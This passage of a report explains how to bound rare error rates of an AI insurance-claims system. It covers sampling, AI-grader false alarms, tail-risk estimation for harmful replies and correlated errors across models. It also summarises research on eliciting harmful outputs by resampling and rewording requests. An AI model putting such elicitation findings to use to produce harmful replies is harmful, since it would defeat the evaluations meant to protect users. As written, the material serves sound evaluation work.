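The upper bound is the highest error rate still compatible with a test result at a stated confidence, here 95%. Suppose the true rate is *p* and the insurer checks *n* claims. Each claim is free of error with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them are is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

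(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When *p* is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and the bound is 3.0/n. At any higher error rate, more than 95% of samples of size n would contain at least one error.

After 500 clean claims, the bound is 0.6%. That rate would mean 60,000 wrong denials a year. If nobody corrected them, they would cost members $6 million, three times the overall tolerance. After 2,000 clean claims, the bound is 0.15%, or $1.5 million, which just meets the working tolerance.

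A similar calculation works when the sample contains errors. With an average of *m* = *np* errors per sample, the chance of finding at most one is about e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is 4.74. The chance of finding at most two is about e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2), which falls to 5% when *m* is 6.3. Dividing these values of *m* by *n* gives the upper bounds on the error rate *p*.

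| Errors found | Upper bound | Bound with 2,000 claims | Claims needed to show 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.15% | 2,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 0.237% | 3,160 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.315% | 4,200 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 0.526% | 7,010 |

The number of claims the insurer decides hardly affects these bounds, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. Two thousand clean claims give a bound of 0.15% whether they come from 10 million claims or 100 million. But at 20 million claims a year, staying within the $1.5 million limit would require an error rate of no more than 0.075%, and the insurer would need 4,000 clean claims to show that it met this rate. The formulas also assume that errors are independent. If errors in the sample cluster, it provides less information than its size suggests.

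### Projected error and the bound above it

Suppose the reviewer finds one error in a sample of 2,000 claims. The projected error, which is the best estimate for all the claims the sample represents, is 0.05%. That comes to 5,000 uncorrected denials and $500,000 a year, a third of the working tolerance.

The upper bound is 0.237%, or $2.37 million, which exceeds even the overall tolerance. An insurer that looked only at the projected error would pass the system comfortably, although a system that exceeds the limit could easily have produced the same result. The insurer should therefore compare the upper bound with its working tolerance and use the projected error as its best estimate of what members are losing.

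The smallest possible test often fails good systems. A system that costs members $500,000 a year averages one error per 2,000 claims, so 63% of samples that size would contain at least one error and fail. A larger test that allows a few errors is fairer. With 7,010 claims and up to five errors allowed, the same system would pass 86% of the time. The present system, which costs members about $3 million a year, would average 21 errors in that test and almost never pass.

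The insurer has to choose the sample size and the permitted number of errors before it starts. Suppose it finds one error in 2,000 claims and then checks another 1,160 to reach the 3,160 in the table. A system exactly at the limit would pass on the first attempt 5% of the time and after the extension another 2.6%, so the risk of wrongly passing it is 7.6%. Testing many versions of the model also raises this risk. If the insurer tested ten versions that were all exactly at the limit, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed.

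Each of the four claim types has its own limit of 0.15%, so the insurer needs 2,000 clean claims of each type, or 8,000 in total, to show that all four meet it. A single clean sample of 2,000 across all four types would contain only about 500 scans, too few to rule out a 0.6% error rate among them. The fairer test of 7,010 claims per type would require checking about 28,000 claims. At $5 each, that would cost $140,000, which is affordable next to a limit of $1.5 million.

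### Sampling by value

These dollar figures assume an average loss of $100 per error. If the average were $200, finding no errors in 2,000 claims would leave $3 million of harm possible. The average is also hard to measure when a few large errors cause most of the loss.

Auditors face the same difficulty with accounts in which a few entries are very large, and they often use monetary-unit sampling, which selects items in proportion to their value. For the insurer it would work as follows:

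1. Add up the value of all the claims. Suppose the 10 million claims come to $1 billion, an average of $100 each.
2. Divide the total by the planned sample size. With a sample of 2,000, the interval is $500,000.
3. Pick a random dollar within the first $500,000. Go down the list of claims with a running total, and select the claim that contains that dollar and the claim that contains every 500,000th dollar after it.
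4. Check each selected claim and record what share of its value the system got wrong.

A $10,000 claim now has a 2% chance of selection and a $100 claim has a 0.02% chance, while any claim of $500,000 or more is certain to be selected. Each selected claim represents $500,000. If none contains an error, the upper bound is 3.0 × $500,000, or $1.5 million. One wholly wrong denial gives a projected error of $500,000 and a bound of $2.37 million, as before.

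The method also handles partial errors. If the system underpaid one selected claim by 20%, the projected error is 20% of $500,000, or $100,000. A complete error would add $870,000 to the bound, so this one adds 20% of that, or $174,000, and raises the bound to about $1.67 million.

The advantage is clearest when the harm comes from a few large errors. Suppose members lose $3 million a year because the system wrongly denies 300 claims of $10,000 each. Those are 0.003% of claims, so 94% of random samples of 2,000 claims would miss them all, which would lead the insurer to conclude that losses were at most $1.5 million. But they account for 0.3% of the dollars, so a monetary-unit sample of the same size would include six of them on average and would miss them all only 0.25% of the time.

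Other AI operators could sample in the same way by assigning each test item a value for the harm a wrong output would do, then selecting items with probability proportional to that value. A help desk could use the size of the refund a customer requests. A hospital testing AI-written notes could give more weight to notes about patients on dangerous drugs.

This works badly when the recorded stakes are wrong. Suppose each of the 300 denials was for a $100 test, but going without the test left the member with a $10,000 hospital bill. The members still lose $3 million, but the claims' recorded value is only $30,000. The sample would miss all 300 denials 94% of the time, as often as a random sample of claims would. In the other 6% of tests, the insurer would find a loss 100 times the recorded stake and project it to $50 million. The estimates average out correctly over many tests, but the estimate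 from a single test is either zero or far too high.

Auditors know this weakness from monetary-unit sampling, which is better at finding entries that are too high than too low and can never select an entry recorded at zero. They look for missing amounts in other ways, such as starting from delivery records instead of the ledger. The insurer could likewise set a minimum stake for every claim, take a separate random sample of small claims, and follow up some denials to check whether the recorded stakes match what members lost. It should not let the claims model set the stakes, because a model that misreads a claim may also get its stake wrong.

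### When the grader errs more often than the system

Many developers have another AI model grade the outputs, because human graders are slower and more expensive. This works well enough for common errors, but when errors are rare, the grader's own mistakes can outnumber the system's.

Suppose 0.1% of decisions are wrong, and the grader catches 90% of the wrong ones but also flags 1% of the good ones. The share it flags is:

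0.1% × 90% + 99.9% × 1% = 1.09%

The insurer would see an error rate nearly eleven times too high. Harm worth $1 million a year would look like $10.9 million, and only about one flag in twelve would be a real error. Improving the grader's accuracy on wrong decisions would hardly change this, because even if it caught all of them, it would still flag 1.1% of decisions.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes six months in which AI graders at MagicSchool AI, a company that makes AI tools for teachers and pupils, made 2.5 million checks and flagged 140,000 failures. A second AI model re-examined the flags and disagreed with 94% of them. The second model could also be wrong, so 94% isn't a measured false-alarm rate, but analysts could not treat the flags as a count of errors. In one case, a supplier upgraded the model behind a grader, and the pass rate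 for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not become worse.

The company narrowed its definitions of failure, chose a suitable model for each grader, and for most graders counted a failure only if several runs on the same answer all flagged it. On 2,482 invented test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share of them that were real failures rose from 0.6% to 49%.

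If three runs made independent mistakes, requiring all three to agree would cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to one in a million, but it would also cut the catch rate from 90% to 73%. Runs of one model tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so the real reduction in false alarms is probably much smaller. The narrower definitions suit MagicSchool better than the insurer, because MagicSchool wants a short list of clear failures for its analysts to fix, while the insurer also needs to count ordinary $100 mistakes.

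### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

An operator who knows how often the grader errs can work backwards to the true rate. Epidemiologists devised the usual correction in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. In the form that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives for failure rates, it is:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the insurer, (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) gives 0.1%, which is correct. To use the formula, the operator has people label some answers and compares their labels with the grader's.

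A small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can greatly change the result, because the formula's numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. If the insurer believed the false-alarm rate was 0.9% when it was really 1%, the formula would give 0.21%, about twice the true value. If it believed the rate was 1.1%, the result would be negative.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error that includes uncertainty about the grader. In one of its examples, with a far weaker grader and a high error rate, about 200 human-labelled answers are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within a range of ten percentage points. That may be precise enough for comparing chatbots. For the insurer, with 1,000 good decisions labelled by people and an unlimited number graded by AI, the formula gives a margin of roughly 0.7 percentage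 points on either side of 0.1%.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a failure rate is below a tolerance. The test converts the tolerance into the share of outputs that the grader would flag at that rate, then sets the passing threshold below that share to allow for uncertainty about the grader. For the insurer's 0.15%, this share is 1% + 89% × 0.15%, or about 1.13%. The grader would flag 1% of a flawless system's decisions, so the test has to distinguish 1% from 1.13%. By the paper's formula, people would have to label about 15,000 good decisions to give a flawless system a 50% chance of passing, whereas checking claims directly requires reviewing 2,000 of them.

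Feng and colleagues say their method beats direct checking only when the grader is good enough. Their main illustration uses a tolerance of 25%, at which a false-alarm rate of 1% matters little.

The insurer can get a more reliable estimate from the same grader by having people check every flag. If the grader checks 100,000 claims, it flags 1,089, of which 90 are real errors. Reviewing the flags costs about $5,400 and removes the false alarms. Dividing 90 by the grader's 90% catch rate gives an estimate of 100 errors, or 0.1% of claims. If the catch rate were really 75%, the estimate would rise only to 0.12%, so it is much less sensitive to uncertainty about the grader's accuracy.

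The insurer still has to measure the catch rate on the kind of error it is looking for. MagicSchool's graders caught all 570 failures in a test set the company built, but some graders were tested on only 12 cases. Rohlfs and colleagues, who use a slightly wider interval than the one above, calculate that a grader with a perfect score on 12 cases could still miss up to 26.5% of such failures, compared with 4.6% for a perfect score on 79. They also made every case unambiguous, so the graders may miss subtler failures much more often.

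If a grader never flags anything, the formula can't correct its results, because it gives zero or less whatever the true rate is. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automatic quality check flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, such as mishandled order confirmations.

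The AI grader noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the company had never connected its scores to the check that passed or failed each conversation. That check responded only to crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules. An operator can find this kind of fault with little effort by planting known errors in the test, perhaps 30 of them, and seeing whether the check flags any.

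The correction also fails when the grader is better at judging one system than another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the difference between a grader's catch rate and its false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler found that using the same correction for both models could lead to the wrong conclusion, with high confidence, that the better model was worse.

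For the insurer, this means measuring the grader again after every update to the claims model, a step people often skip. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies a correction based on 164 labelled pairs of review comments to 65,704 pairs, including a type of pair that was absent from the labelled set. The paper says it is plausible, but untested, that the grader's error rates carry over. The grader raised three false alarms in 94 cases, so its true false-alarm rate could be from under 1% to about 9%.

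*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave readers no way to check agreement between graders with a measure that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to cover known problems, so the share in the whole field may differ.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. If they miss 10% of errors, the bound after 2,000 clean claims is about 0.167% instead of 0.15%. If they wrongly mark 0.1% of good decisions as errors, they will report about two false errors in a sample of 2,000 that should have been clean. A second reviewer should therefore check every error the first one reports, which takes little time when there are so few.

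### Running the same question many times

Some harms are too rare to measure with a sample of any practical size. If the insurer's wrong denials cause one death every two years, the rate is one death per 20 million claims. To show by direct count that the rate is no higher than that, the insurer would need 60 million claims without a death, which would take six years. Researchers have developed other ways to estimate how often rare failures happen, mostly for harmful replies from chatbots.

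Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, Broadwater ran 90 prompts up to 100 times each and compared the results with a benchmark-style test of three runs. Two small models scored almost the same in the short test, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Across 100 runs, however, the first failed two and a half times as often as the second under the broadest definition of failure.

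Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hid the difference. That can't be the whole explanation, because extra runs make an average steadier but don't change its expected value. Based on the mix of replies over 100 runs, the weaker model should have scored about 0.88 in the short test. The two tests probably also differed in how they were scored.

Repeating prompts separates those that always fail from those that fail occasionally, but it doesn't replace testing a wider range of prompts. If 90 prompts produced 9,000 error-free replies, the upper bound on the failure rate for those prompts would be 0.033%. Among prompts in general, as many as 3.3% could still fail every time. An insurer that can run 9,000 checks should normally run them on 9,000 different claims.

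Even a model that seems safe will produce some harmful replies if it is asked enough times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When they took only the most likely reply to each request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% had at least one harmful reply. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

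The 74% is a share of requests, not replies. If each of those requests had produced one harmful reply in 10,000, the failure rate per reply would be 0.0074%. An AI model also graded the replies. If it wrongly flagged an average of one in every 10,000 safe replies, those errors alone would cause 63% of the requests to be counted as having produced a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes, but the 74% includes any false alarms.

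### Making rare failures common and weighting them down

Drawing 10,000 replies to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw replies from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weight each reply by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 draws and the altered version gives it once in ten. Each time the altered version gives the reply, it counts as one thousandth of a failure. In 500 draws from the altered version, the reply appears about 50 times, and 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. In 500 draws from the real model, it would probably not appear at all. Monetary-unit sampling also selects large claims more often and adjusts for that afterwards.

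In their tests, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies with 10 to 20 times fewer draws. It needs access to the model's internal parameters, and companies that rent a model from a supplier usually lack that access. It also depends on a grader, and weighting does not remove the grader's mistakes.

### Forecasting from a small test to full deployment

An operator also needs to know how a system might answer questions that nobody has asked it yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a test of a few hundred queries to try to predict the worst results among tens of thousands. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

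Jones and colleagues first estimate the probability that each test query will produce the unwanted behaviour. A single reply is less informative, since a query with a 1% chance of failure will usually look safe. They then rank the queries by this probability and study how it rises towards the top of the ranking. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests a regular pattern among the riskiest queries. If *p* is a query's probability of failure, plotting −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the share of queries at least that risky should give nearly a straight line. They fit the line to the ten riskiest queries and extend it to shares as small as one in 100,000.

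The test of this forecasting method used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. The method used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of failure among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries gave a forecast that was too low 72% of the time.

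The average miss, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so a true risk of one in 10,000 could be forecast as one in 200 or one in 500,000. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure in a whole deployment missed by less, by a factor of about 20 on average when the test had 1,000 queries. In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a substitute for the probability of harmful replies in general, because it took much less computation. In a smaller experiment that sampled full replies, the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 on average.

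A developer can use forecasts like these to tell when a failure unseen in testing is likely to appear after release, but they are too rough to show whether the insurer's losses are $1.4 million or $1.6 million.

### When an estimator returns zero

Estimates of how often a very rare event happens are hard to check because the true rate is usually unknown. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu compared several estimators on models small enough for the estimates to be checked. Each rare event was harmless and consisted of the model choosing a particular word or piece of a word as its next output. They used reference rates from about 4 billion random inputs per input type and chose events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

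Estimators that searched for inputs that trigger the event often found none and returned exactly zero, even though the event did happen. Like a clean sample, such a zero needs an upper bound on how often the event could still occur. Another estimator never returned zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For instance, a one-in-a-million event could be six steps in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance, and a computer can estimate each of those chances from a modest number of samples. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered.

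The best estimator depended on how errors were penalised. When Parulekar and Liu penalised high and low guesses about equally, their method performed best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When they penalised low guesses more, the estimator that guessed too high did best. Under that scoring, the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is nearly five times the penalty for one ten times too high. This kind of scoring is the right choice for checking a tolerance, because a low estimate can lead to a dangerous system being passed, while a high one usually leads to extra testing.

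The models had at most four layers, far fewer than current systems, and Parulekar and Liu say their method does not certify safety. Even the reference rates were unreliable for the rarest events. At a rate of one in a billion, 4 billion inputs contain only about four events, so the measured rate could easily be off by half.

### When the test differs from real use

A bound estimated from a random sample of last year's claims applies only to last year's mix of claims. Suppose the rate of uncorrected errors is 0.05% for ordinary claims and 1% for claims involving a new treatment. If the new treatment made up 2% of claims during the test, the overall rate was 0.069%, or $690,000 a year. If its share then grows to 12%, the overall rate rises to 0.164%, or $1.64 million a year, which exceeds the working tolerance even though the system has not changed. The test could easily have missed the higher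 error rate for the new treatment, because a sample of 2,000 would have included only about 40 of those claims, and two-thirds of such samples would have contained no errors in them.

The methods for rare failures also need a match between test and use:

| Method | What has to match | What happens if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The prompts and the model's settings | The rate is precise but describes the wrong prompts |
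| Importance sampling | The questions, and the altered model must be able to fail in every way the real one can | The estimate leaves out some failures and is probably too low |
| Forecasting from a small test | Test queries and later queries must come from the same source | The forecast may miss a new group of riskier queries altogether |
| Breaking an event into steps | The statistical description of the model's internal states | The estimate can be far too high or too low |

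Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change the risk of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For one request, the most dangerous rewording raised the probability of a harmful reply from about one in 8 million to 28%. They then used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the worst risks among the other 70%. But they had split one set at random, so the two parts were similar by design. Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, and they warn that real attackers may change their questions in response to the model's replies.

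Tests with artificial users or tasks have their own problems. Caban cites an experiment in which an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which AI model played the customer, and a benchmark in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. An operator who counted those passes as correct would undercount errors, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

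The insurer can protect itself against a change in the mix by testing each kind of claim separately and recalculating the total as the shares change. If it had known the error rates for ordinary claims and the new treatment, it could have predicted the rise to $1.64 million without another test. It can't do this for a kind of claim that was missing from the sample, so staff should decide those claims until the insurer has tested enough of them.

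## Finding errors that share a cause or fall on the same people

The insurer tests its system as if errors were independent, but a single fault in the model, a prompt or a data source can cause thousands of wrong denials. Errors with a shared cause can make the harm harder to predict and less evenly spread, even when the average error rate stays the same.

### Steady losses and sudden ones

Suppose two systems each leave an average of 15,000 wrong denials a year uncorrected, which is the insurer's working tolerance. In the first system the errors are independent, so the yearly number has a standard deviation of about 122, the square root of 15,000. In 95% of years it falls between roughly 14,760 and 15,240, and members lose close to $1.5 million every year.

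In the second system, all the errors come from a fault that appears in one year in ten and causes 150,000 uncorrected denials. Members lose nothing in a normal year and $15 million in a bad one. The long-run average is still $1.5 million a year, but a bad year costs seven and a half times the overall tolerance.

In a year when the fault doesn't appear, the insurer could check all 10 million claims and find no errors in the second system. That result would be correct, but it wouldn't show how often the fault appears. The insurer also has to identify what could affect many claims at once, such as a model update or a change in policy wording, and run a new test whenever one occurs.

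### What related test cases are worth

Test cases can be related too. A developer might write one template for a knee scan and vary the name, date and price to make 20 test claims. If the system decides one of them correctly, it will probably decide the others correctly, so the 20 claims provide less information than 20 unrelated ones.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Leslie Kish proposed in 1965 for surveys that interviewed several people in each neighbourhood. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, applies it to language models that classify texts. For groups of equal size, it is approximately:

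design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of test cases in each group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation within groups, which is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between groups. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and every case counts in full, but if ρ is 1, all the cases in a group turn out the same way, so each group counts as a single case.

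If the insurer's 2,000 test claims come from 100 templates of 20 claims each, with a correlation of 0.1 between claims from the same template, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 2,000 claims then give as much information as about 690 independent ones. If none contains an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 3.0/690, or 0.435%, instead of 0.15%. Members could be losing $4.35 million a year, more than twice the overall tolerance.

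Adding more variations of the same templates would hardly help. With 200 claims per template, the insurer would have 20,000 claims, but together they would be only about as informative as 960 unrelated claims, and no number of variations could raise that figure above 1,000. The insurer would do better to write more templates or draw 2,000 unrelated claims from its records.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using the reduced sample size in a bound like this is only a rough approximation. For the insurer, it errs on the side of caution. If a few templates are faulty and the system gets 10% of the claims wrong in each of them, the correlation is about 0.1 and an exact calculation gives a bound of about 0.34%, which is still $3.4 million.

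A bigger difficulty is that a clean test can't be used to estimate ρ, because its results don't vary. The insurer has to take the correlation from earlier tests that found errors, and measured values differ a lot. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, reports a correlation of 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt, so its 2,400 answers provided only as much information as 407 independent ones. At that correlation, the insurer's clean test would not rule out $8.85 million in losses.

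Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, used Anthropic's models to measure how much related questions widen the margin of error on three public benchmarks. Accounting for them made the margin 1.1 times as wide on one reading test and 1.9 times as wide on a set of maths questions translated into several languages. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the margin was three times as wide, so the questions gave only about as much precision as a ninth as many independent questions.

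### When the same members bear the errors

If 15,000 wrong denials each fall on a different member, 15,000 members lose $100 each. If they all fall on 1,500 chronically ill members, each would have ten wrong denials and lose $1,000. The total is $1.5 million and the error rate is 0.15% in both cases. Even people who object to adding up harms across different people could add up the ten losses, because one member bears them all.

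Errors could easily concentrate this way. Chronically ill people claim for the same few treatments repeatedly, so a system that misreads the rule for one drug may deny the same member every month. If each of the 1,500 members files 50 claims a year, the system gets 15,000 of their 75,000 claims wrong, or 20%. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.15%, a member with 50 claims would have only about a 0.3% chance of two or more uncorrected denials in a year.

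### When many employers use the same algorithm

Several companies can also make errors about the same person if they all use similar software. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes Kyle Behm, a job applicant rejected by one employer after another. Behm eventually learned that the employers all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected a mental health condition.

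Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can reduce the quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is better than what it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking that is available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

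If two firms hire using the same algorithm's ranking, the second to choose has to take the runner-up from a list that may be wrong. Its own ranking would give it a fresh judgment of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people overall if both used their own, less accurate rankings.

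This loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models. Overall welfare is also a total, so it can stay high while every firm rejects the same people.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of concentration. They trained several models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. In one version the models shared their training examples, and in the other each had its own. They then compared how often every model failed the same person with how often that would happen if the models failed independently.

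Sharing training examples generally made the models fail the same people more often, although the error rates were nearly identical. Comparing racial groups revealed little of this, because the people every model failed were scattered across the groups. The results were mixed when the models shared a base model instead. In the image tests, models trained from scratch were the most likely to fail the same people. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) reports that improving individual models mostly did not reduce these shared failures.

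The best evidence from real decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play online games. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained its records for 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers. Among people who applied for four positions, pymetrics recommended rejecting 10% from all four; among those who applied for ten, 4% from all ten. It recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications on average, so if its recommendations had been independent, roughly 3% of the first group and 0.02% of the second would have been rejected from every position.

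For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants whom every company ignored was close to the number expected if the companies had decided independently. But the researchers had designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected repeatedly even by employers that decided independently.

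These rejections are also not necessarily errors. Someone who is badly suited to ten jobs should be turned down for all ten. Bommasani and colleagues found that the outcomes coincide far more often than they would if the decisions were independent, but they didn't test whether the games predict performance at work, so their data don't show how many of the outcomes were wrong.

### How often different language models make the same mistake

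Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether buying models from different companies makes errors independent, using a leaderboard of 71 models. Three papers from 2026 tested the same thing on other tasks: *The Oracle's Fingerprint* on forecasting, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* on grading, and Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* on competition maths.

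| Source | How often errors coincided | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% if they chose at random |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | The errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77 | Typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items | Fewer than one item if errors were independent |
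| Chen | All 67 models were wrong on 5.2% of problems | 2.3% as predicted from how often pairs of models fail together |

Some of this overlap has causes other than a fault the models share. Most models do worse on hard questions, and one wrong option may be more plausible than the others. If the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Chen's 5.2% is only 17 problems, and faulty keys or misread answers may well account for several of them, since the 67 models included some of the strongest available in mid-2026.

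The overlap is still a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to have more similar errors, even when they come from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same among AI judges that pick the better of two answers. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The design effect also applies here, with *m* as the number of judges, so these three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

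Suppose the insurer adds a second model, also 99.5% accurate, and has staff review every claim on which the two disagree. If the errors were independent, both models would wrongly deny only about 250 of the 10 million claims. With a correlation of 0.56, they would both wrongly deny about 28,000, so the review would miss more than half of the first model's 50,000 errors. The true correlation for claims could be quite different, so the insurer should measure it before paying for the second model.

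A majority vote among many models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

Some pairs of models seem to fail independently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. Hossain and colleagues also found that six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five weaker models doubled this to 3.8. But the top three models alone were slightly more accurate than all 11 together.

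Kim and colleagues simulated what such overlap could do to job applicants. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank résumés and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

A second simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person, suggested the opposite. Average job satisfaction, measured only among people who were hired, was higher when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose from several offers.

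### Why insurers worry about losses that arrive together

Companies that sell insurance against AI errors depend on losses being independent. If 1,000 clients each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million and will rarely pay more than $17 million. If all the clients rely on one model and fail together, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance of having to pay $1 billion.

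Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure at a shared supplier that caused a thousand losses at once (Tom's Hardware, *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*). The insurer AIG, which had proposed AI exclusions to regulators, said it had no immediate plans to use them but wanted the option.

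Chubb, another large insurer, tells its clients that AI errors repeat across transactions and that losses may become more correlated. According to Bolivar in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has warned that such losses could spread across industries and countries and are hard to model.

Insurers have a commercial reason to stress this danger, since it helps justify exclusions and higher prices. Even so, Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* reports that Munich Re and Greenlight Re now underwrite losses from errors by AI screening tools.

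### When 0.15% is more than a million people

An average can also hide a group that is a tiny share of users but large in number. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with overlap among the three groups.

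The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that, of the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, 0.15% was about 1.2 million people and 0.07% was about 560,000. A bad answer could hurt these people, though most of them may have received good ones. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in measurement could greatly change the figures.

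We would learn almost nothing from ChatGPT's average error rate about how it treats people who may be suicidal. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If ChatGPT went from answering all of these messages well to answering them all badly, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. A random sample of 2,000 messages would include about one such message.

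OpenAI therefore tests such conversations separately. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated graders scored the updated GPT-5 as behaving as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would be wrong, because OpenAI picked conversations in which the model was likely to fail. To estimate how many people were harmed, OpenAI would need the failure rate in ordinary conversations of this kind and evidence of what happened afterwards.

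### Tracing the cause and finding the people affected

The insurer can look for shared causes and concentrated harm in four steps:

1. **Group the errors by cause.** For each wrong denial, the reviewer records the policy clause, the type of treatment, the model version and the source of the data. Five errors that involve the same clause probably need one repair.
2. **Split the results by the people affected.** The insurer compares error rates and losses per member for groups it chose in advance, such as chronically ill members, older members and those who file claims in Spanish.
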